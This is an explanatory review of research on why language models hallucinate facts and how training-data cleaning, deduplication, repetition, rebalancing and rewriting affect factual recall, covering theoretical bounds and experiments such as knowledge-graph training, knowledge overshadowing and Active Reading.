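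A model can also make errors when its corpus leaves nothing out. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. When it completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction is based only on "out of" in both cases. It therefore cannot match "her mind" to the first sentence and "his mind" to the second, and it gets at least half of its completions wrong, however clean its training text is. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D, which is correct.

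Limited memory also causes hallucination. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) considered a model that has seen every true fact and so can treat everything else as false. It only has to recognise what it has seen, but it doesn't have enough memory to store everything exactly. They proved that, under the log loss common in training, the most efficient use of its memory is to be confident about every true fact and also about some false ones. They found this tendency in experiments with small transformers trained on random strings and pretrained models fine-tuned on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

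Their theorem also gives the minimum memory needed to avoid such errors when true facts are a tiny fraction of plausible claims. A model that accepts every true fact and a share ε of the false claims needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. If ε is 1 per cent, that is about 6.6 bits, and each halving of ε adds another bit per fact. Making the model abstain when its confidence is low doesn't avoid this requirement, because it then rejects more true facts as well. Cleaning the training data could help by removing junk text that takes up memory the model could use for facts.

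### Errors on infinitely many questions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a more sweeping conclusion without using statistics. They define truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and say a model hallucinates if it gets even one input wrong. They then apply a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

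The argument begins with a numbered list of models at every stage of training and a numbered list of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. A stronger version requires the correct answer to each question to differ from the answers of all models up to that number, which makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. Better training data would not help, because the list already includes the model at every stage of its training.

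This truth is constructed to contradict the models, and the proof does not show that anyone would ever ask the questions they get wrong. The definition is also so strict that "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the one correct output, so the database program above would hallucinate constantly. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, object that such a definition makes impossibility much easier to prove. For example, if a sequence of zeros and ones can continue either way, no model can know the next digit.

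Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random, with a chance of 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are above 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million.

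Suzuki and colleagues also proved that, with enough good data, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is. Their algorithm memorises the answers to short questions. It needs training questions from the same distribution as users' questions, with correct answers, although the researchers note that it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be correct.

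It also needs an enormous amount of data. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 27²¹ examples, or about 10³⁰. They acknowledge that the number is huge and present the algorithm as a reply to the diagonal argument, not as a practical method.

The reply is compatible with the singleton bound. As a corpus grows to cover almost every question people ask, the missing mass falls towards zero, and the minimum error rate falls with it. But the decline may be slow. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes.

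### Valid output and broad output

A model could avoid errors by saying very little, so another line of theory studies how much a model must leave unsaid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) frame this as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. They define a language as any infinite set of valid strings, so it could stand for a set of true statements. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its members one at a time. After each example, the algorithm must produce a valid string it hasn't yet seen, and it gets no feedback. It wins if it stops making errors after some finite time.

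Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can win for every countable list, meaning any list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. The algorithm gives up breadth to do so. For example, if the valid strings are the multiples of an unknown whole number, and the examples so far are 12, 24 and 36, then 48 is valid whatever the number is. But 42 is a gamble, because it is valid if the number is 6 and an error if it is 12. A cautious algorithm keeps to a narrow part of the language to avoid such errors. In this simple case, more examples eventually settle the question, but for many richer lists they never do.

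Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for most interesting lists of languages, no model that writes one token at a time can learn from valid examples alone to produce every valid string and no invalid ones. If the training data also include examples marked as invalid, a model can learn to do both for every countable list. They see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which identifies the model's bad answers.

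Their result is a problem for the idea of a perfectly clean corpus, because the trade-off is unavoidable when a model trains only on valid examples. Leaving unlabeled false statements in the text would not help, because the model would treat them as valid. Statements clearly marked as false could help, which is another reason to keep pages that state a myth and then refute it.

Later work has made the trade-off look less severe. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable list, covers half of the target language, measured by density, with only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent's examples may use up the other half.

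Panigrahi and colleagues study algorithms that may keep making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they constructed a list of languages for which that is the lowest rate an algorithm can achieve. For some lists, the opponent can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a correct string. All these lists are uncountable, meaning that no numbering could include every language on them. But the sets of statements that computer programs can define form a countable list, so these results give little reason to expect a fixed minimum error rate for real models. Unlike the singleton bound, they also don't predict how many errors a model will make after training on a corpus of a given size.

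### What perfect cleaning could achieve

The singleton bound assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real corpora to produce higher error rates, because base models also copy the falsehoods in them. Cleaning can remove those additional errors. If a calibrated base model got 30 per cent of its birthday statements wrong and the bound for its corpus was 19 per cent, perfect cleaning could lower the error rate by at most 11 percentage points.

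A developer could also bring the measured singleton rate to zero by deleting every singleton or copying each one. Neither would add new facts to the corpus, and the theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the source. Miao and Kearns have run experiments on whether copying changes how often a model hallucinates.

Two other changes to the data would lower the bound itself. One is to add text that covers more facts, which reduces the missing mass. The other is to add more examples that answer obscure questions with "I don't know". The singleton rate doesn't count these examples, and a calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as its training text does. Ordinary web text contains few of them because people rarely write a page to say they don't know something, and a filter that only removes false statements would not add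 more.

None of this applies to a model that contradicts a document in its prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, because a system could check each answer against the document.

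## What happened when models were trained on true facts alone?

When a model trained on web text gives a wrong answer, researchers usually can't tell whether the fact was missing from the training data, stated incorrectly there, or poorly learned by the model. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by training models from scratch on data they could search completely.

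The Google DeepMind team took its data from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of subject, predicate and object. For example, the year the Tellin Bridge opened would be stored as "Tellin Bridge", "opening year", "1931". The researchers put a special token before each part to mark its role, joined the parts into one string, and trained the models on these strings in the usual way.

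The researchers tested each model by giving it a subject and a predicate and letting it complete the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if the training data did not list that object with that subject and predicate. By this standard, a mistake in the Knowledge Graph could not affect the results. The data contained correct answers and no examples of "I don't know", so a model that lacked a fact had to guess.

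Hron and colleagues divided the data by subject, so that everything about one person stayed in the same group. Otherwise, a model could have worked out a supposedly unseen age from a date of birth. They used most of the triplets to train both the language models and a set of error detectors. They used a second group to train only the language models, and kept a third group of 19,311 triplets from both. The full dataset had over 550 million triplets, and the team also drew a 10 per cent sample and a 1 per cent sample, the smaller with about 6.5 million triplets. They trained models of five sizes, from 3 million to 1.6 billion weights, for up to 200 passes over the 1 per cent sample, 20 over the 10 per cent sample and two over the full dataset.

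### Errors on seen and unseen facts

After the longest training on the 1 per cent sample, the largest model still got about 5 per cent of answers wrong on facts it had seen in training. This was at temperature 1, where a model picks answers at random in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer, the error rate fell to about 1.5 per cent. So in most of the failures at temperature 1, the model's most probable answer was right, but random sampling picked a different one.

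When a question has several right answers, setting the temperature to zero reduces how many of them a model gives. Suppose an album has ten tracks and someone asks the model 16 times to name one. At temperature zero, it names the same correct track every time, so its precision is perfect, but it gives only a tenth of the answers it was taught. Hron and colleagues measured this coverage, called recall, and found that it fell as precision rose.

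No model got its error rate on unseen facts below 50 per cent. The models could presumably guess some objects from general patterns, but nobody can work out a track name or a date of birth that way. Training for longer eventually made the guesses worse, so the number of passes that worked best for seen facts was too many for unseen ones.

Reaching a low error rate on seen facts took at least 20 passes over the data, whereas developers typically train on their text once or a few times. It also took unusually large models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that training makes the best use of a given amount of computing when the model has roughly one weight for every 20 training tokens. The best models in the triplet experiment had about ten times as many weights as that.

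Models of the same size, trained for the same number of passes, made more errors when trained on the larger 10 per cent sample of facts than on the 1 per cent sample. With ordinary text, more data usually lowers a model's loss. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary text repeats facts and phrases, so a larger corpus repeats old material as well as adding new material. In their data each fact appeared only once per pass, so every extra triplet was something new to memorise.

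### Are a better model's errors harder to catch?

The language models still made some errors after this training, so Hron and colleagues tried to detect those errors. Each model answered every question from its training data five times, and a detector learned to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The best detectors were copies of the language model with all their weights retrained for the task.

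Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector, because if a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95 per cent accurate. The researchers therefore measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of errors caught. By a score that combines the two, detectors did worst on the largest and longest-trained models. The team concluded that the errors of better models are harder to detect.

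Part of this result follows from larger models making fewer errors, however. Hron and colleagues treat their combined score as independent of how common errors are, but precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on that. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of right answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 425 alarms, of which 94 per cent are correct. If only 50 are wrong, it raises about 88 alarms, of which 46 per cent are correct. The researchers acknowledge that the varying error rates strongly affected their detectors and that they did little to adjust for this. The finding still matters in practice, because users of a better model will face more false alarms for every error caught, but it is weaker evidence that a large model's errors look more like its right answers.

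### How far do triplets resemble natural text?

Hron and colleagues say triplets make the task both easier and harder than ordinary pretraining. The model doesn't have to learn grammar or recognise one fact in several wordings. But triplets have little in common, so learning one seldom helps the model learn another.

An experiment with invented facts suggests that bare lists are a poor way to teach models. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make up events, describe each one in a structured fact sheet, and turn the sheets into documents in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. They then further trained existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 per cent fiction and 95 per cent web text. The fact sheets improved the models' answers to questions less than the documents did, even though the models went through the smaller set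 of sheets more times. Models might therefore learn the Knowledge Graph's facts better from varied prose. However, Hron and colleagues tested their models in exactly the format used for training, which is an easier test than a user's freely worded question.

Models can also need many passes to learn facts from questions and answers rather than triplets. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Qwen2.5, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion weights, correctly answered about half of its training questions about new facts after three passes and over 95 per cent after 20.

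The error rate can be lower. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) trained the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model on 155,844 questions and answers about invented people. After five passes, it correctly answered all 384 questions sampled from the training data. The training set was far smaller than the 6.5 million triplets, and its questions covered the same biographies in several ways, so the model could be trained on a fact more than once per pass. A perfect score on 384 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.8 per cent.

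*It's All Training* (2026) reports a test with larger models and more natural text, although it isn't a replication. The company Pleias and its academic partners used language models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. They trained several models on this text alone. The largest has 13 billion weights and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. The models that generated the text worked from Wikipedia passages but could still have introduced mistakes, so the corpus is carefully sourced but not known to be true.

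The team then asked the models what they knew about 500 subjects from the training articles. Another language model split the answers into single claims and checked each against Wikipedia. For the largest model, the article supported 46 per cent of claims, contradicted 10 per cent and did not settle the rest. About 18 per cent of the settled claims were false. Some of these may concern details the model never saw, because for most articles the training text drew only on the opening summary.

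OLMoE, which also uses about 1 billion weights per token, trained on about 5 trillion tokens, much of them from the web, and about 17 per cent of its settled claims were false. The larger Pleias model was no more accurate per claim, despite its carefully sourced corpus. But it was more efficient, training on only 50 billion tokens, and Wikipedia supported a larger share of its claims. The sourced text did seem to help among smaller models. Pleias's 600-million-weight model got 21 per cent of settled claims wrong, against 34 per cent for Qwen3 at the same size, but the two models differ in too many other ways to credit the data alone.

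The researchers also asked about 600 subjects that were not among the training articles. The largest Pleias model declined to answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for subjects it had trained on. When it did answer, 38 per cent of its settled claims were false. A fifth of the training questions had called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The examples of abstention had clearly changed the model's behaviour, but it still often guessed when it should have declined.

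### Confident errors arrive with knowledge

When a model lacks a fact, it often guesses with high confidence instead of low confidence. To examine why, Zucchet and colleagues followed small models, most with 44 million weights, throughout training. They trained the models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. They then tested each person's facts in sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting its training text.

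Learning went through three stages. First, the model learned overall frequencies, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of an ideal guesser who knows those frequencies but nothing about any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model learned which facts belonged to which person only in the third stage.

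During the plateau, the model was building the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the fact is needed. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model from scratch but supplied the attention patterns of an already trained model, and the plateau disappeared.

They also tested the models on people who were not in the data. When a name is unfamiliar, the best prediction gives each possible birthplace a probability that matches how common it is. But as soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to hallucinate, making confident but wrong predictions about strangers. This may also explain why extra passes over the triplets eventually made guesses about unseen facts worse.

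The models could not have copied these errors from the training text, which did not mention the strangers. The singleton bound implies that a calibrated model would also be wrong about most of the strangers, but its low confidence would indicate that its answers were unreliable. The models in this experiment were less confident, on average, about strangers than about people they had seen in training, so their confidence was still some indication of unreliability.

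### When one true fact displaces another

In the triplet data, each fact appeared equally often. In ordinary text, some facts are far more common than others, and a model can combine pieces of true statements into a false one. Miao and Kearns (2025) showed this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training simple bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on true film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. After "drama", the model can give the year of any drama, so it easily attaches the wrong year to a film. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about zero to about 50 per cent.

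Large transformers can process the whole prompt, but they sometimes answer as if part of it were missing. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a prompt sets two conditions and the model gives nearly the same answer as it would if the prompt had set only one. When they asked OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered Albert Einstein. The researchers counted 11,365 affirmative mentions and 7,265 negated ones in OLMo's public training corpus.

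To control how often each answer appeared in training, the researchers fine-tuned models on questions about invented events, with one answer 10 to 100 times as common as another. They asked about the rarer cases and measured how often a model gave the common answer instead. They divided this rate by how often the model gave the common answer when it was correct. The table shows the result for a large and a small model.

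| Model and question | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights), when an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Pythia (410 million), when an event happened | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights), where it happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Pythia (410 million), where it happened | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

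A follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned the trend into a formula. The team trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, so that no outside knowledge could interfere. If *P* is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones, the relative error rate *R* follows

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*c),

where α and *P*c are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the imbalance therefore adds the same amount to the error rate.

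The same kind of formula, with different constants, also holds for model size and for the length of the prompt relative to the words that distinguish the rarer fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the rarer fact, and a model that gives that word too little weight may name the country's leader. Formulas fitted to the random sequences predicted error rates on the invented facts with an average relative error of 8 per cent. The formulas must stop holding at some point, because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, and Llama 2 had already reached that on random sequences in the earlier study, at an imbalance of 100 to 1.

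This result may be compatible with the triplet experiment, in which larger models made fewer errors, because the studies measured different errors. Hron and colleagues counted every wrong answer, while the overshadowing studies counted only answers that replaced the rare fact with the common one. An unrelated wrong answer from a small model therefore counts as an error only in the triplet experiment. Unlike the overshadowing data, the triplets also had no built-in imbalance between common and rare facts. Larger models may well remember more facts overall and still be more prone to replacing rare facts with common ones.

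An overshadowed fact may still be stored in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues devised a decoding method that gives more influence to the neglected words in the prompt. With no further training, it raised Llama 2's accuracy on the dates of invented events from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent, so the model had evidently stored many of the facts it had failed to give. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traces overshadowing to competing pathways in the model's attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer.

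Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KSHSeek*, describe a related error that they call knowledge-shortcut hallucination, in which the model follows a pattern from training examples that only superficially resemble the question. In their example, six of seven commercial chatbots answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from software version numbers, where 9.11 comes after 9.9, but they did not have the chatbots' training data to confirm this. The later reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly.

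In their own experiments, the team combined four public question sets, on science, finance, trivia and basketball, and assumed they contained no mistakes. Each question came with a passage that normally contained the answer, so many of the errors they studied were failures to use the supplied text. They counted an error as a shortcut if the wrong answer shared words with similar examples in the training data.

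To reduce shortcut errors, Wang and colleagues deleted examples that closely resembled examples from a different subject, about half a per cent of the finance, trivia and basketball sets. In a fine-tuned model with 774 million weights, these errors fell by 6.5 per cent, and the general quality of its answers barely changed. The method did little for a model with 124 million weights. The researchers used the same similarity scores to choose which examples to delete and which errors to count, so part of the small improvement could come from how they counted errors. Even if the whole effect is real, it came from removing examples that the researchers believed to be true, which a filter for false statements would have kept.

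## Can repeating, rebalancing or rewriting the data make models learn rare facts?

A model can train on a true statement and still not learn the fact, as when only a single council report names the Tellin Bridge's foundry. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data.

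Models have grown much larger since then, and they know more obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If better filtering had taught models many more rare facts, the newer ones should have scored somewhat higher. Li discarded questions that a more capable model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which makes the link with size look stronger than it is. But discarding those questions doesn't obviously explain why newer models did no better.

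### Forgetting between exposures

Models miss rare facts partly because they forget them during training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and added 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. The team tracked the probability that the models gave to the correct endings of test sentences.

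Each exposure raised this probability, which then fell again as the model trained on other text. Every doubling of the number of training steps since the exposure erased about the same share of the original gain. If the fact reappears before the gain has disappeared, the gains add up and the model eventually learns it. If the gaps are longer, the model starts from scratch each time, and longer training does not help. Chang and colleagues call the longest workable gap the learnability threshold. Its exact value is uncertain because they estimated it by extending their forgetting curves, and they measured probabilities instead of the answers a model would write.

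A model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, but a model that had already seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had seen 170 billion. The threshold also depends on the batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes in each step. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter, so a developer can change which facts a model learns without changing the corpus.

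### How many facts fit in a model?

Storage also limits what a model can learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and calculated how much information the models must have stored to reproduce them. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

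*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) later estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, but this figure includes all memorised data, not only facts a model can use. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the total amount memorised stopped growing and the model kept less of each example.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on text that was seven-eighths junk. The junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, each appearing too rarely to be learned. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of 1,000 people, it did no harm. A filter for false statements would not have helped, because the junk was no less true than the useful text.

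Labelling the useful text cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold. The researchers put a special token in front of each useful biography, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. They did not tell the models what the token meant. Source labels might therefore provide some of the benefit of filtering without deleting any text.

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits. Each biography contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name, so the model can store roughly 294 million biographies.

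| Training conditions | Useful bits per weight | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 294 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 147 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 7 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled | 0.5 | 74 million |

The largest useful dataset in the experiments covered 20 million people, so most of these figures are extrapolations. The first row would also require training on about 29 trillion tokens (1,000 exposures to each of 294 million biographies, at about 100 tokens per biography), almost five times the pretraining text of Olmo 3.

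Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model with 7 billion weights could in principle hold all of it, so having too few exposures to a fact is often a bigger problem than having too little space. The largest models have already stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but they don't recall them reliably. When those models reasoned before answering, they failed to recall only 11 to 12 per cent of the facts. Larger size improved storage more than recall, so extra space would do little for these facts.

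### Changing the mixture

Developers can show a model facts more often by increasing the share of its training data that comes from fact-rich sources. Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such shares by mixing invented biographies with educational web pages.

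Small increases in the share of biographies in the training text often had no effect until the share crossed a threshold. A model with 410 million weights learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30 per cent of the text, but at 40 per cent it answered about 80 per cent of the test questions correctly. More training did not make up for a low share. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, the accuracy of a model with 70 million weights stayed near zero even after it had seen each one about 3,000 times.

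Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. Training rewards a model for lowering its average loss, so it uses its limited capacity for whatever lowers the loss most. A rare fact comes up so seldom that storing it lowers the average less than learning another common pattern of web text. Their theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact is proportional to

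1/*M*^(α + 1),

where *M* is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. For their data, the theory gave an exponent of 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. The team found a similar relationship in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to how often facts appear in training data.

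In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, by contrast, more exposures recovered most of the capacity lost to junk. The junk was too rare to learn, so the models probably had little else to store, whereas web text always contains more patterns to learn.

The theory suggests that deleting some facts from the training data can help a model learn more facts overall. Gu and colleagues found that the 410-million-weight model reached 37 per cent accuracy on the 1.28 million biographies when they trained it on only half of them and showed it each one twice as often. Keeping 56 per cent raised accuracy to 40 per cent, but keeping 62.5 per cent made each biography too rare again, and accuracy fell back to almost zero.

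A less wasteful remedy is to add brief statements of the facts. Gu and colleagues took real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and added short entries giving only a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text the same. When the entries equalled 10 per cent of the original biographies' length, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30 per cent it learned 20 times as many. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had found bare fact sheets less effective than prose, but Gu and colleagues used their short entries alongside prose.

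These thresholds also make small experiments less reliable. A small model may show no benefit from a fact-rich dataset that would help a large one, so a developer who tests data only on small models could throw away useful text.

### Repeating selected examples

Developers can also repeat particular examples. Miao and Kearns tested this as a way to reduce hallucination by fine-tuning four pretrained transformers on samples of 10,000 invented biographies. They also checked the theory about singletons and found that, as with their film records, models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less. They then repeated a random 5 per cent of the examples ten times each in the last third of training. In T5-Small, a small model, with a singleton rate of 28 per cent, the share of false statements in freely generated biographies fell by about 40 per cent.

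Repetition reduced hallucination by making the model overconfident about the repeated examples, not by teaching it more facts. An overconfident model generates those examples more often and doubtful ones less often. It can fall below Kalai and Vempala's minimum hallucination rate, which applies in full only to a calibrated model. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level after the repetition began, while it kept improving in a model trained without repetition. A user who asks about a particular obscure person would therefore gain little. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might also bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

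The benefit depended heavily on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent. This smaller reduction is the better guide to what chatbot developers could expect, because GPT-2 has the same basic design as most current chatbots, whereas T5 uses separate components to read and write text. Repeating examples both early and late did not help any of the four models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reran the simpler bigram experiment and found a modest reduction in hallucination that did not grow steadily with more repetition.

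### Restating facts in different ways

Users rarely phrase a question the same way as the training text, so a model needs to learn a fact apart from its wording. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis studied this in *Facts in Stats* (2025) with tiny transformers and 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens. They created ten kinds of surrounding text, placed each fact in one to nine of them during training, and tested it in the others.

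When each fact appeared in very few kinds of text, some tiny models never learned to recall it in other kinds, however long they trained. This happened only when the kinds of text differed in certain ways. More variety solved the problem but slowed learning, so a moderate amount worked best when training time was short. These results show why variety can matter, but developers can't use them to work out how many restatements a real fact needs.

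Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tested restatement on real facts. In their method, a model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as placing events on a timeline, linking a new fact to a familiar one or writing quiz questions. It then carries out each suggestion to produce training text. The team trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia articles that contained the answers to 3,449 difficult questions. They compared several kinds of training text and generated about 4 billion words of each.

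| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The generated questions and answers contained the required facts at least as often as the Active Reading text, so coverage does not explain the difference. Lin and colleagues attribute it to variety, because the Active Reading texts shared fewer phrases with one another. The smaller model learned slightly less from text generated by a 70-billion-parameter model than from text it had generated itself.

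*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) also found that variety helps. Adding more generated text of one kind eventually stopped helping, but training on a mixture of documents and questions kept improving a model's knowledge and outperformed retrieval on a reading test.

The articles in Lin and colleagues' first experiment were only about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia. When they added 16 times as many other articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They restored it by adjusting the weights more at each step and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text, though they don't know why the extra text helped.

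Applying the method to all 6 million articles generated a trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in total, counting repeats and ordinary text, which is more than Olmo 3 used in pretraining. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent, higher than the score of a Llama model 50 times its size. On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known facts, its score rose only from 64.3 to 68.5 per cent.

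### What about deduplication?

Deduplication seems to conflict with these methods because it removes repetition. Kirchenbauer and colleagues summarise evidence that careful deduplication reduces recitation and often improves general performance, but also that models do better on questions about people and things that appear often in their training data.

Deduplication conflicts less with learning rare facts than it seems to, because it removes repeated text, while recall depends on how often a fact appears in any wording. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, exact copies at first raised the probability of a correct ending more than paraphrases did, but the models also forgot what they had learned from exact copies faster. By the end of the run, the gains were similar. A developer could therefore remove exact copies and add differently worded statements of the facts worth keeping.

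Deduplication can also change which of two conflicting claims a model learns. If dozens of travel pages copied the paragraph that wrongly dates the Tellin Bridge to 1913, deduplication could reduce those copies to one and make the model more likely to learn the correct year. It would also remove repeated copies of a correct encyclopaedia entry, which could make the model less likely to learn the correct year.

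Miao and Kearns say their results challenge the practice of deduplicating everything. At most, their experiments support exempting selected examples from deduplication during fine-tuning. They did not test the accidental copies common in web corpora, and they acknowledge that too much repetition could make a model worse at learning general rules, such as how to add.

### Training against common wrong answers

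Repeating or restating a rare fact makes it more probable, but a common wrong answer may still be more probable. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the rare fact's low probability and the wrong answer's high probability. The team, mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, blame factual errors on imbalance in the corpus rather than noise, because common facts can displace rare ones, as in the overshadowing studies. They advise against rebalancing the corpus, which could introduce new biases, and change the training objective instead.

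They first ask a base model a sample of questions from one category, such as the capitals of regions, and list its most probable wrong answers. They keep the 20 most frequent as a pool of errors. They then pair each correct answer with five errors from the pool and apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the correct answer in each pair more probable relative to the wrong one. Because DPO can do this while lowering both probabilities, they also train the model to predict the correct answer in the usual way. They call the method reinforcement learning, but it uses pairs prepared in advance rather than answers the model generates during training.

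The main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, many about obscure subjects. The table shows accuracy for the full method and for each of its parts.

| Model | Before | Usual training only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 13.1% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 16.3% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 23.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 50.2% |

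Ordinary training on the correct answers accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement in the Qwen3 models. For Llama 3, that training alone lowered accuracy, and only the combination helped. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights improved most, from 19.4 to 63.4 per cent.

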